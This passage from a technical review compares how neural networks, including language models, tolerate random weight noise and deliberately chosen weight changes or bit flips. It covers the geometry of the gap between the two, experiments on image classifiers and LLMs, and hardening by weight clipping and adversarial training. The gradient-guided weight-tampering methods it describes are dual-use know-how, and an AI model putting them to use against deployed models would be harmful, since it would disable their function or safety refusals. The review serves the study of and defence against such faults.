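Rescaling can also make the worst case arbitrarily bad. The first layer of the original network has a Euclidean length of 1.25. Rescaling with α = 1/100 reduces this to 0.0125, so a change of that length can set the whole layer to zero, and the network then outputs 0 for every input. Dinh and colleagues use the same argument for ReLU networks in general. The only measure they could not undermine by rescaling was the highest loss within a randomly chosen subspace of weight changes. That measure also failed when the network stored each group of weights as a direction and a separate scale, a common practice.

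Some weights in a language model's attention layers can also be rescaled without changing the model's output. These layers relate parts of a text by multiplying two sets of numbers called queries and keys, so scaling up the weights that produce the queries and scaling down those that produce the keys by the same factor leaves the result unchanged. This makes comparisons between models at a fixed noise level less reliable. Chen and colleagues measured the basins of Qwen2.5 models in absolute noise per weight, so part of the difference between small and large models could come from the scale of their weights.

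### Normalizing the changes

The usual remedy is to measure changes relative to the weights. Peng and colleagues scale each random direction layer by layer:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖wᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the part of the random direction that falls in layer i and wᵢ is that layer's weights. Moving a distance of 0.1 along this direction changes every layer by 10% of its own length, whatever α is.

*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applies the same idea to curvature, multiplying it by the squared length of the layer's weights. In the six-weight network, the curvature for w₄ times the squared length of the first layer is 32 × 1.5625 = 50. After rescaling with α = 10, the product is still 0.32 × 156.25 = 50.

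Both methods fail when the rescaling affects a single hidden unit instead of a whole layer. Multiplying w₁ and w₂ by 10 and dividing w₅ by 10 also leaves the six-weight network's function unchanged, but it increases the first layer's length from 1.25 to 7.15. Noise set at 10% of the layer's length is then almost six times as large for w₃ and w₄, although those two weights have not changed. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization for deep neural networks* (2021) gives this kind of rescaling as a reason to consider the general problem unsolved.

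Some measures are unaffected by rescaling. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) defines a version of curvature that stays the same under both kinds of rescaling, but it covers only one chosen layer at a time, and curvature is a poor guide to the effect of changes as large as a flipped exponent bit. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) replaces the weights with path values, the products of the weights along each route from input to output. In the six-weight network these are w₁w₅, w₂w₅, w₃w₆ and w₄w₆, and rescaling changes none of them. However, memory errors and attackers change weights rather than path values, so an error in w₆ changes both w₃w₆ and w₄w₆.

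Proportional noise also passes both tests, but it leaves weights of zero alone, and many hardware errors don't.

In some hardware, the largest weight in a layer sets the scale of the errors in that layer. Multiplying the whole layer by 10 then makes the errors ten times larger too, so the network tolerates them as well as before. Multiplying only one unit's weights by 10 can widen the range for the whole layer and enlarge the errors in all its other weights. A measure that stays the same under this second rescaling would not reflect a real difference between two chips. Such measures are useful for comparing functions, but a claim about a particular chip has to be about the weights as that chip stores them.

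### Benchmark scores and likelihood

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of noise. The flat basins appeared in right-or-wrong scores, while likelihood changed smoothly. If noise lowers the output of the six-weight network from 0.5 to 0.05, the answer is still yes, but the squared loss rises from 0.25 to 0.90.

Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model with 127 million weights and measured its loss on web text under Gaussian noise. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

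| Standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.05 | 3.07 | 3.13 | 3.68 | 4.62 | 7.41 |

A loss of 3.05 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 21, and a loss of 4.62 to about 1 in 100. The loss rises at every step, with no abrupt change that could mark the edge of a basin. Doubling the noise from 0.005 to 0.010 quadruples the increase in loss, from 0.02 to 0.08. Curvature explains this pattern. Zero-centred noise is as likely to move the weights up the slope as down it, so the slope's effect cancels on average. The effect of curvature remains, and it grows with the square of the noise.

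Differences in scoring may also explain why studies disagree about which abilities have basins. Peng and colleagues found that safety stays level as noise increases and then drops abruptly, whereas general ability declines gradually from the start. Chen and colleagues attribute the gradual decline to likelihood-based tests of ability. They scored the answers that models wrote instead, and found basins for general ability too.

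The safety score can mistake other text for a refusal because Peng and colleagues count a response as safe if it contains typical words of refusal. When they tested a version of Llama 2 without safety training, it sometimes repeated its instructions, and the keyword detector counted the repeated text as a refusal. With 80 test prompts, the score moves in steps of 1.25 percentage points, so it doesn't reflect any change too small to turn a refusal into an answer. Likelihood reflects such changes, but it also falls when a model merely rewords a correct answer.

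## The view that noise tolerance says little about deliberate changes

A network can keep working after every random change in a long test and still fail under a deliberately chosen change of the same size. Sun and colleagues support this claim with a geometric argument and with measurements. The geometric argument uses only some probability and the earlier expansion, in which a weight change a alters the loss by about aᵀg + ½aᵀHa.

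### The average direction and the worst one

Suppose a has a fixed Euclidean length r and points in a random direction in a space of d weights. Each component of a is as likely to be positive as negative, so the slope term aᵀg averages to zero. The products of two different components average to zero for the same reason, which leaves only the squares. The squares add up to r², and each has the same average, r²/d. The average rise in loss is therefore

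r² · tr(H) / (2d)

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of all its curvatures. Since tr(H)/d is the average curvature, a random change does about as much harm as average curvature allows.

A chosen change can point straight up the slope, which adds r‖g‖, or along the direction of greatest curvature λ, which adds ½r²λ. The most it can add is

r‖g‖ + ½r²λ

and it reaches this maximum only if the two directions coincide.

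A hypothetical network has a million weights, and training has brought the slope of its loss to zero. The loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in the other 999,999, for an average of about 0.0101. A change of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.00005 on average if its direction is random, and by 0.5 if it is in the direction of highest curvature, which is about 9,900 times as much. Random noise would have to be about 100 times as long to raise the loss as much on average.

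If the one large curvature were 200 instead of 100, the worst case would double, but the average rise would grow by only 1%, which a noise test could hardly detect.

With no slope, the ratio of worst to average harm is dλ/tr(H). If all the curvatures were equal, this ratio would be 1 and a noise test would measure the worst case exactly, so the argument depends on curvature being very uneven. The six-weight network illustrates why we can expect this. If its output of 0.5 for the input (1, 2) is correct, the loss and its slope are zero, and for small changes the loss depends only on how far the output moves. To a first approximation, only one direction in the six-dimensional weight space changes the output. That direction has a curvature of 55 and the other five have none, so the worst direction is six times as harmful as the average one.

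Each further training example that a network fits exactly adds at most one curved direction per output. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, which allows at most 500,000 curved directions. ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers, has more than 21 million weights, so at least 97% of its directions would be flat. (This count assumes a squared loss and a perfect fit, which real training only approximates.)

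### How closely a random direction follows the slope

If the slope is not zero, it opens a second gap between random and chosen changes. Sun and colleagues measure how much of the steepest possible rise a random change captures:

η = |aᵀg| / (r‖g‖)

A value of 1 means that the change points straight up or down the slope, and 0 means that it runs at right angles to it. Their Theorem 1 gives the probability density of η when k weights change:

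p(x) = 2Γ(k/2) / (√π · Γ((k−1)/2)) · (1 − x²)^((k−3)/2)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large k, the factor (1 − x²)^((k−3)/2) is close to zero once x exceeds a few times 1/√k, and the average of η is about 0.8/√k.

In the six-weight network, a random change has on average 0.34 times the effect of the steepest one. With 21.8 million weights, roughly the size of ResNet-34, the average is 0.00017. About three random changes in a million would reach 0.001. The chance of reaching 0.01 is below 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰, so drawing more samples would not help.

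Sun and colleagues checked this with 10,000 random changes to a language model, each with a length of 0.0005. Judging by the gradient, the steepest change of that length would raise the loss by 0.044. Of the random changes, 99.5% moved the loss by less than 0.00007, which is less than 1/600 of that amount. The theorem predicts an even smaller figure, 0.000025.

The same arithmetic shows that a little knowledge helps an attacker a lot. Suppose every slope is equally steep, and an attacker moves each weight by the same amount but guesses the harmful direction correctly for only 51% of the weights. Most of the effects cancel, leaving 2% of the greatest possible rise, which is still more than 100 times the rise from a typical random change.

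Training reduces the gradient of the training loss, but an attacker may want to change a different quantity, such as the probability of one particular wrong answer, which has its own gradient. When the six-weight network outputs exactly the right answer of 0.5, the gradient of its loss is zero, but the gradient of its output has a length of 5.2.

### Equal changes with different signs

Sun and colleagues tested the argument on five networks by moving every weight up or down by the same amount. In the random version, the direction of each move was random. In the chosen version, they computed the gradient once and moved each weight in the direction that raises the loss. The two changes have the same Euclidean length, largest single change and number of changed weights, and differ only in their signs.

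| Network and score | Unchanged | Random, 0.001 | Chosen, 0.001 | Random, 0.01 | Chosen, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 on ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 72.5 | about 72.5 | 22.2 | 30.3 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | 94.3 | about 94.3 | 36.1 | 75.1 | 10.0 |
| Grammar parser, correct links (%) | 87.3 | about 87.3 | 80.6 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
| Transformer translating German, BLEU | 35.33 | about 35.33 | 33.62 | 34.82 | 0.17 |
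| LSTM language model, log perplexity | 4.25 | about 4.25 | about 4.25 | about 4.25 | 4.52 |

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that the classifier sorts into a thousand classes. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. Lower is better for log perplexity, which is a loss, and higher is better in the other rows.

In a network of this size, random signs match the harmful ones for half of the weights, give or take about 0.01%, so the helpful and harmful changes almost cancel. Changes of 0.001 with random signs had no measurable effect on any of the five networks, but with chosen signs, the two image classifiers each lost more than 50 points. The ImageNet network lost 10.3 points even with chosen changes of 0.0001, a tenth of the size of the random changes that did it no measurable harm.

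Random changes also do harm once they are large enough. The ImageNet network lost 42 points with random changes of 0.01, and at 0.1 random and chosen changes both reduced it to guessing. This fits the expansion, in which the harm from a chosen change at first grows in proportion to its size, while the average harm from noise grows with the square of its size. The gap is therefore widest for small changes. It is also much narrower than the theorem might suggest when measured by the size of noise needed to do the same damage. For the parser, random changes of 0.01 did slightly more damage than chosen changes of 0.001.

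An attacker doesn't need to change every weight. When Sun and colleagues moved the 100 weights with the steepest slopes in the ImageNet network by 1 each, accuracy fell to 0.1%. Moving 100 random weights by the same amount had no measurable effect. The same network design trained on CIFAR-10 withstood both changes, and a difference appeared only at a distance of 10, where accuracy was 44.8% for the chosen weights and 77.1% for the random ones. The gap between worst-case tolerance and noise tolerance therefore depends on more than the network's design.

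The ImageNet test may exaggerate the damage. Sun and colleagues computed the gradient from the same validation images they used to measure accuracy, so they may have tailored the change to those images. For CIFAR-10, they computed the gradient from training images and measured accuracy on separate test images. Accuracy still fell by 58 points, so tailoring is unlikely to account for most of the effect.

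In another respect the test is too mild, because a single gradient calculation may not find the worst change. Sun and colleagues prove that this method comes close for very small changes, assuming that the loss is convex nearby. When the limit applies to each weight separately, as it does here, the bound on the estimate's error grows in proportion to the number of weights. With 21.8 million weights, the guarantee is of little use at 0.001, and the true worst case may be worse than the table shows.

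The steep directions are spread unevenly through a network. Sun and colleagues changed at most ten weights in one type of component at a time and found the normalization layers the most sensitive. These layers adjust the scale and average of the values passing through the network, so one weight affects many values. Convolution weights, which the network applies at every position in an image, were more sensitive than weights it uses only once. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, were fairly robust, because changing a few of these numbers affects only a few words.

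### Unlucky combinations of device errors

Sun and colleagues chose their changes as an attacker would. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, looked for equally harmful changes among the errors that an analog chip could produce. They assumed that the chip uses write-verify, which keeps each weight within 0.03 of its intended value. According to measurements they cite, write-verify can keep weight errors below 3% and the average accuracy loss below 0.5%.

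Their search minimizes a constant c times the network's total margin for the right answers, plus the amount by which the largest weight change exceeds 0.03. A larger c favors doing harm over respecting the limit, so they look for the largest c that still keeps every weight change within the limit. The table compares the result with the lowest accuracy in 100,000 random simulations.

| Network and images | Trained accuracy (%) | Worst of 100,000 random runs (%) | Found by search (%) |
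|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.12 | 97.34 | 7.35 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31 | 60.12 | 4.27 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14 | 88.77 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23 | 25.33 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75 | 43.98 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59 | 66.43 | 0.06 |

The worst random run lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 40 points on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. VGG-16 lost only 5 points in its worst random run, but within the same limit, the search found errors that left it with almost no correct answers.

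This comparison is looser than the one by Sun and colleagues, because the random and chosen changes have the same limit per weight but may differ in overall size. Yan and colleagues report that about 65% of the weights in the worst-case LeNet either did not move or moved by the full 0.03. Random errors are spread over the whole range. Some of the gap may therefore come from the size of the changes rather than their direction.

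The damaged LeNet failed differently from how a noisy network might. It classified almost every digit as a 1, but most actual 1s as a 2 or a 3. Its average confidence was 0.90 when it was wrong and 0.47 when it was right, so a monitor that flags low-confidence answers would have tended to flag the right ones and miss the wrong ones.

To keep worst-case accuracy within 5 points of the trained accuracy, Yan and colleagues had to tighten the limit on the error in each weight to 0.009 for LeNet, 0.003 for ConvNet and 0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy stayed below 20% even with a limit of 0.001. These limits may be optimistic, since a better search could find more harmful errors within them.

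The figure for ResNet-18 seems to clash with the results of Sun and colleagues. Their ResNet-34's accuracy fell to 36.1% when every weight moved by 0.001, yet ResNet-18 kept 92.11% accuracy on the same images under a limit five times as large and a more thorough search. The two networks differ in depth and training, and probably in the scale of their weights, so a limit of 0.005 in ResNet-18 can't be treated as five times 0.001 in ResNet-34.

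In their 2026 summary of this work, Qin and colleagues concede that such combinations may be exceedingly rare. This matters to an engineer worried about accidents, because if the errors in different cells are independent, as the simulations assume, a combination close to the worst one may never occur on any chip. But Yan and colleagues note that fabrication defects have local and global correlations, which could make some harmful patterns more or less likely than they would be under independent noise.

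An attacker who can calculate the harmful combination and write it into memory does not have to wait for it to occur by chance, so its rarity does not matter for tampering. The search is therefore stronger evidence about tampering than about hardware failure, which Yan and colleagues designed it to study.

### Cliffs in language models

Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction in the same three 2024 language models in which they found wide basins under random noise: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-8B-2410. They adjusted the direction step by step to increase the loss, resetting its length after each step to match that of Gaussian noise. They measured general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests at increasing distances along the resulting direction.

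Chen and colleagues found that every score collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted, in all three models. They compare the result to a cliff and relate it to a common explanation for adversarial inputs, which is that a space with very many dimensions almost certainly contains a harmful direction even if most directions are safe. Language models have far more weights than the networks that Sun and colleagues or Yan and colleagues tested, which leaves more room for such a direction.

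All the curves have already reached maximum damage at the first step, so they show less about distance than the word "cliff" suggests. The edge must lie closer to the trained weights, but the plots don't show how close. A model that fails at half the smallest distance tested would produce the same plot as one that fails at a thousandth of it.

Matching only the Euclidean length also lets the search put the whole change into a few weights, which random noise never does. Yu and colleagues had already shown that removing one weight can leave a language model unable to write sensible text, so a collapse under this rule is not very surprising. Limiting the change to each weight, as Sun and colleagues did, would be a harder test of the claim that language models have cliffs on all sides of their basins.

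Chen and colleagues accept that a small change to the weights in the worst direction can damage a model badly, but they argue that averaging it over random noise can still limit the harm from deliberate changes.

### Whether the two kinds of tolerance go together

A network that tolerates the worst possible change within a given limit also tolerates random changes within that limit, because they can't do more harm than the worst one. The reverse does not hold. In the experiments, ResNet-34 tolerated random changes of 0.001 almost perfectly but failed under deliberately chosen changes of the same size. Surviving a noise test therefore doesn't show that a network would survive tampering. The experiments don't establish whether networks that tolerate noise better also tend to tolerate tampering better.

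The average rise does limit the worst rise, but only very weakly. If no curvature is negative, the largest can't exceed the sum of them all, so with no slope, the worst rise is at most the average rise times the number of weights, d. In the example with a million weights, an average rise of 0.00005 implies only that the worst rise is at most about 50, when it was actually 0.5. The limit would be weaker still for a network with billions of weights.

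Results from the five networks tested by Sun and colleagues hint at a stronger relationship. Random changes of 0.01 lowered the ImageNet network's score by 58%, the CIFAR-10 network's by 20%, the parser's by 9% and the translator's by 1%, and made almost no difference to the LSTM. Chosen changes of 0.001 lowered the first four scores by 69%, 62%, 8% and 5%, and again barely affected the LSTM. The networks rank in the same order in both cases, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But this is weak evidence, because there are only five networks, and they perform different tasks with scores that are hard to compare.

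The correlation between tolerance of random noise and tolerance of deliberate changes may also come from differences in the scale of the weights. In networks with batch normalization, such as ResNet-34, a normalization layer brings the values it receives to a standard scale, so multiplying the weights just before it by ten leaves the network's output practically unchanged. This rescaling also makes the slopes for those weights ten times smaller and their curvatures a hundred times smaller, so the network tolerates changes to them that are ten times as large, whether random or deliberate. Networks that differ in the scale of their weights could therefore show a strong correlation even if one kind of tolerance had no bearing on the other. A better test would compare many networks of the same design, trained on the same data, and measure the changes relative to the weights.

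Chen and colleagues trained versions of one 127-million-weight language model by different methods. The versions that lost less performance under Gaussian noise also lost less during later fine-tuning, which is evidence that noise tolerance can carry over to changes that are not random. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't search for the most damaging direction, and a training method could protect against fine-tuning without protecting much against such a search.

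Adding noise during training directly raises noise tolerance, so its effect on worst-case accuracy would help show whether the two kinds of tolerance are linked. Yan and colleagues ran this experiment but published conflicting results. The 2022 paper gives ConvNet a worst-case accuracy of 63.71% after noise training, compared with 4.27% after ordinary training. The 2023 version lists 3.71% for the same network, training method and limit. The higher figure would mean that both kinds of tolerance improved together, while the lower one would mean that noise training did not help in the worst case. The results also differ for LeNet (18.58% and 81.58%) and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (32.84% and 2.84%). Each pair of figures differs only by a missing digit or two swapped digits, which suggests copying errors in at least one of the papers.

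## The view that training can harden weights against both

The conflicting figures from Yan and colleagues leave open whether training a network to tolerate noise also protects it in the worst case. Stutz and colleagues have clearer results. They trained an image classifier with 5.5 million weights in several ways, then exposed each version to random bit errors and to deliberately chosen bit flips. The versions that lost less accuracy to random errors generally lost less to chosen flips too, and Stutz and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of tolerance are well aligned.

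Supporters of this view attribute the protection to redundancy. If a network relies on a few large weights, a random error in one of them does a lot of damage, and an attacker with the gradient can find them immediately. Training that spreads the same work over many weights makes each one matter less.

Suppose a single weight of 1 multiplies an input of 1. With 8-bit integers and a range of ±1, flipping the weight's top bit reduces it to about zero, and the output falls from 1 to about 0. If ten weights of 0.1 each multiply an input of 1 instead, their sum is still 1, but the range has shrunk to ±0.1, so a top-bit flip lowers the output only to about 0.9. An attacker now needs ten flips to bring the output to about zero. Random errors are ten times as frequent across ten weights, but each does a tenth of the damage, and at low error rates they rarely occur together. The typical (root-mean-square)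 error in the output is then about a third of what it was with one weight.

### Why clipping during training spreads the work

The simplest way to get this redundancy is to clip the weights throughout training. After each update, the training program sets any weight above w_max to w_max and any weight below −w_max to −w_max. The quantization range adapts to the weights, so it can't extend beyond these limits.

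Smaller errors alone don't explain why clipping works, because the errors shrink only in proportion to the weights. Rescaling alone therefore doesn't make a network more robust. Stutz and colleagues found that clipping at 0.1 even raised the average error relative to the size of the weights.

The gain comes from combining the limit with the loss function. A classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. With ten classes, if the right logit exceeds each of the others by m, this probability is

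1 / (1 + 9e^(−m))

A logit gap of 2 gives a probability of 45%, a gap of 5 gives 94% and a gap of 10 gives 99.96%. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training keeps widening it.

A tight limit on the weights makes wide gaps between logits hard to reach. With a limit of 0.1, the largest weights were up to five times smaller than without clipping, depending on the layer. Because the effect multiplies across layers, making all the weights five times smaller in a three-layer network without normalization would make the logits 125 times smaller. The network can only make up for this by using more of the weights in each layer, and in the clipped classifier fewer weights were zero and more were close to the limit.

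Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training a clipped network towards a probability of 0.9 for the right class instead of 1, with the remaining 0.1 shared among the other nine. This removes the pressure for wide gaps, because the loss is lowest at a gap of about 4.4 and rises beyond it. The table shows the result for CIFAR-10. Confidence is the average probability of the predicted class, and p is the bit error rate.

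| Limit on the weights | Test error, no bit errors | Test error at p = 1% | Confidence, no bit errors | Confidence at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.32% | 32.05% | 97.42% | 78.43% |
| 0.15 | 4.42% | 13.08% | 96.90% | 88.41% |
| 0.15, target of 0.9 | 4.67% | 29.40% | 88.22% | 47.55% |
| 0.05 | 5.44% | 7.18% | 95.90% | 94.73% |
| 0.025 | 7.10% | 8.18% | 84.69% | 83.28% |
| Up to 0.2, set for each layer | 4.71% | 6.53% | 96.68% | 95.83% |

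With the softer target, clipping loses most of its benefit even though the limit is the same, which is good evidence that the limit alone doesn't protect the network. A limit of 0.025 is too tight for the network to make confident predictions at all, and its accuracy without bit errors suffers. Setting a separate limit for each layer works best, because the natural range of the weights differs a lot between layers and a single limit may constrain only a few layers.

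Clipping during training also avoids the danger of cutting a large weight that a finished network depends on.

### Training with random bit errors

Stutz and colleagues then added bit errors to the training itself. Each training step works like this:

1. Clip the weights and quantize them.
2. Run a batch of images through the quantized network and compute the gradient.
3. Flip each stored bit with probability p, run the same images through the damaged network and compute a second gradient.
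4. Add the two gradients and use the sum to update the undamaged weights, which the program keeps at full precision.

The first gradient preserves ordinary accuracy, while the second pushes the weights toward values that still work when damaged. Training on CIFAR-10 introduces errors only once the loss falls below 1.75 (guessing among ten classes gives 2.30), because errors from the start can prevent the network from learning.

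At p = 1.5%, an 8-bit classifier without clipping had a test error of 68.65%. Clipping at 0.1 reduced this to 12.22%, and adding random errors during training reduced it further to 8.65%. With separate limits for each layer, the error was 8.14% with clipping alone and 7.02% with random errors added. Most of the improvement therefore comes from clipping. Training on random errors without clipping makes some weights larger, and it preserved the network's logits slightly less well than clipping alone.

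The errors have to be new at every training step, because a network trained on one fixed pattern can come to depend on it. Stutz and colleagues trained an unclipped network on a fixed pattern at p = 2.5%, and its test error on that pattern was 7.87%. Its test error rose to 14.14% on the same simulated chip at a higher voltage, where p is 1% and only some of those errors remain. Even with clipping, a network trained on a fixed pattern had a test error of 61.59% on random patterns at p = 2.5%.

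Networks trained on random errors also did well on error patterns measured from real chips. One clipped network had a test error of 9.37% on a chip with 2.75% of its bits wrong, and 9.00% on a chip with 1.08% wrong, where the errors lined up in columns. But training on weight errors didn't help with errors in the input images. When 0.1% of the input bits were wrong, the test error was 10.8% for a clipped network and 11.3% for one also trained on weight errors.

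### Results against chosen bit flips

For deliberate flips, Stutz and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole network and can flip a limited number of bits, at most one per weight. They follow the gradient to find flips that either raise the loss in general or make the network give the same answer for every image. Some searches cover only the first or last layer. They report the worst test error from 80 runs.

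Adversarial bit error training replaces the random errors in step 3 with harmful flips found by a short search of the same kind. The table gives the test error on CIFAR-10 for 8-bit networks. All the clipped networks use a clipping limit of 0.05.

| Training | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
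| Clipping | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| Clipping and random errors | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| Clipping and chosen flips | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

With up to 320 flips, the unprotected classifier is no better than guessing, while the one trained on chosen flips has a test error of 26.22%. This training lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point.

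Random-error training does nearly as well as training on chosen flips. The network trained on chosen flips is clearly better only at 320 flips, and the two are within three points at the other budgets. Stutz and colleagues call clipping and random-error training strong baselines, which surprised them because training on random noise generally does little against adversarial inputs. They suggest that the amount of damage in training is a likely reason. At p = 2%, every training step flips about 880,000 of the network's 44 million bits, including 110,000 top bits, while the attacker flips at most 640.

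Training on chosen flips helps much more on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, than on CIFAR-10. With 240 flips, the test error was 90.11% after clipping, 81.16% after random-error training and 41.66% after training on chosen flips. It fell to 31.23% when the search during training aimed at a randomly selected wrong answer. Stutz and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 benefits less partly because clipping alone works well there. Training also becomes too difficult with many flips, so they trained the CIFAR-10 network on only 160.

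On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped mostly against flips in the first layer. With 320 flips there, it reduced the clipped network's test error from 60.76% to 12.33%. Flips in the last layer then became the most harmful, with a test error of 26.22%. Sun and colleagues also found the early layers of an image classifier more fragile than the later ones, which they attribute to the basic visual patterns that the early layers extract.

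Tolerance to random errors and to chosen flips improved together in these experiments, but even a hardened network remains far more sensitive to chosen flips. With about 440,000 random errors (p = 1%), the network clipped at 0.05 has an average test error of 7.18%, while 320 chosen flips raise its test error to 60.76%.

### What each kind of training penalizes

The expansion of the loss shows how the two kinds of training differ. If every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average loss is approximately

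L(w) + ½σ² tr(H)

so training with random noise penalizes the sum of all the curvatures. Worst-case training penalizes the steepest direction instead. Sun and colleagues minimize a weighted average of the loss at the trained weights and the loss after the most harmful small change, as judged by the gradient. With weight α on the second part and changes of Euclidean length r, this comes to approximately

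L(w) + αr‖g‖

which is a penalty on the length of the gradient. They compute this penalty on each batch of training data, so it still has an effect when the gradients of different batches cancel over the whole training set. If the gradient is zero, the worst small change depends on the largest curvature instead.

In the hypothetical network with a million weights, the curvatures add up to about 10,100, of which the one dangerous direction contributes 100. Flattening that direction completely would reduce the noise penalty by only 1%. Random-noise training could achieve the same reduction by making all the harmless directions 1% flatter, which would leave the network no safer from an attacker. Worst-case training would instead reduce the curvature of the dangerous direction directly.

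In the six-weight network the two penalties are the same, because only one direction has any curvature. Random noise can also protect against the worst case if it reduces the total enough. Cutting it from 10,100 to 50 would at least halve the largest curvature, provided that none is negative. Whether noise training helps against attackers therefore depends on how the curvature is distributed and how strong the noise is. (For bit errors these formulas are only a rough guide, since a flipped top bit is not a small change.)

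### Attacking weights to gain tolerance of device noise

Büchel, Faber and Muir (2021), in *Network insensitivity to parameter noise via adversarial regularization*, train networks against deliberately chosen, worst-case weight changes so that they tolerate the random differences between analog chips. Their device noise is proportional to each weight. They point out that if the noise had a fixed size, a network could gain tolerance simply by making all its weights larger.

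Each training step starts with a search for the change that most alters the network's output, with each weight limited to a fixed percentage of its own value. The training program then minimizes

ordinary loss + β · KL(output before the change, output after it)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and β sets how much KL counts relative to accuracy. KL is zero when the weights are unchanged and can't be negative, so it has no slope there for a search to follow. The search therefore starts from a slightly randomized copy of the weights.

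Büchel and colleagues use a separate measure for the attack because they worry that a training step on the same loss would merely undo the attack's search. This worry may be exaggerated, since Sun and colleagues use the ordinary loss for both the attack and training and still get more robust networks.

The tests covered recognizing items of clothing in small pictures, detecting abnormal heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECGs) and recognizing spoken commands. The clothing classifier has about 500,000 weights and the other two networks about 65,000 each. The table gives the average accuracy under random noise with a standard deviation equal to 50% of each weight.

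| Training | Clothing | ECG | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tested without noise | 91.30% | 99.07% | 80.86% |
| Ordinary | 61.14% | 76.55% | 57.16% |
| Random noise | 87.82% | 94.44% | 67.41% |
| Chosen changes | 85.96% | 86.22% | 73.40% |
| Both | 89.36% | 94.86% | 72.67% |

Training on deliberately chosen weight changes helps a great deal against random noise, but training on random noise itself does better on two of the three tasks. Combining the two works best on those tasks and is close to the best on the third, speech. Büchel and colleagues first claimed only that their method matched others against random variation. The later version of their paper claims that it does better, which is true mainly of the combination.

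The benefit against chosen changes is larger. When every weight could move by up to 10% of its value, a search reduced the ordinary clothing classifier's accuracy from 91.40% to 17.50%, whereas random changes of the same size left it at 90.63%. After training on chosen changes, the classifier kept 78.41% accuracy under attack. The search in this test was designed to alter the network's output, as was the search in training. Büchel and colleagues also ran a search that targeted accuracy directly, which needed considerably larger changes to bring their networks below 70%.

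They also tried to prove that the networks tolerate changes to their weights. For the ECG and speech networks, they replaced each weight with an interval and calculated the range of every output. If the lowest possible value for the right class is above the highest possible value for every other class, no change within the intervals can alter the answer. Their method gave better guarantees than ordinary or noise training for changes below 0.05% of each weight, which is a thousandth of the noise in the table. The calculation is known to be pessimistic, so the networks may tolerate much larger changes than can be proved this way.

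Büchel and colleagues also simulated a year of drift in phase-change memory for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Over a wide range of settings, networks trained on both random noise and deliberately chosen changes to the weights did better than those trained on noise alone.

### The same idea in the service of accuracy

Other researchers train on harmful weight changes to improve accuracy on new data, in the hope that a flat region around the weights generalizes better. Sharpness-aware minimization, a popular method of this kind, first takes a step of length r up the slope, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

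w ← w − η ∇L(w + r · g/‖g‖)

Here η is the size of the training step. Adversarial model perturbation similarly searches for a harmful change to the weights and trains on the resulting loss.

Methods designed for generalization don't automatically make a network tolerant of hardware noise. When Büchel and colleagues tested adversarial model perturbation under 50% noise, it scored 60.60% on clothing, 73.36% on ECGs and 59.91% on speech, about the same as ordinary training. But they had not adapted the method to proportional noise, so these scores are not the best it could achieve.

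Sun and colleagues changed all the weights in the direction of the gradient. They report that networks trained to resist such changes were more accurate than ordinary networks and tolerated the changes better.

| Network and score | Length of the change | Ordinary, before and after | Resistant, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | 0.2 | 94.26, 71.44 | 96.12, 87.92 |
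| ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 0.2 | 66.56, 41.79 | 67.06, 52.51 |
| Grammar parser, correct links (%) | 0.05 | 87.26, 72.32 | 87.89, 82.06 |
| Transformer translating German, BLEU | 1 | 35.33, 11.17 | 35.69, 31.25 |
| LSTM language model, perplexity | 18 | 70.09, 452.03 | 68.28, 70.61 |

With this training, all five networks perform better before their weights are changed and lose less performance afterward. Lower perplexity is better. The difference is very large for the language model, perhaps suspiciously so, because the test moves the weights along a single gradient and the training penalizes the length of that same gradient. A search that recalculates the gradient after every step might find harmful directions that this test misses. The size of the change is also not scaled to the size of the weights, so some of the gain could come from larger weights rather than from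 redundancy.

The protection also has a limit. A change of length 0.5 reduces the resistant CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 21.42%, not far above the ordinary network's 13.77%.

### Where the hardening runs out

One objection is that this training fixes the number of flips in advance. On CIFAR-10, every hardened network has a test error above 77% with 640 flips, which is 0.0015% of its bits. On Tiny ImageNet, a network trained on 160 chosen flips had a test error of 61.06% with 160 flips and 97.73% with 240, compared with 99.5% for guessing among the 200 classes.

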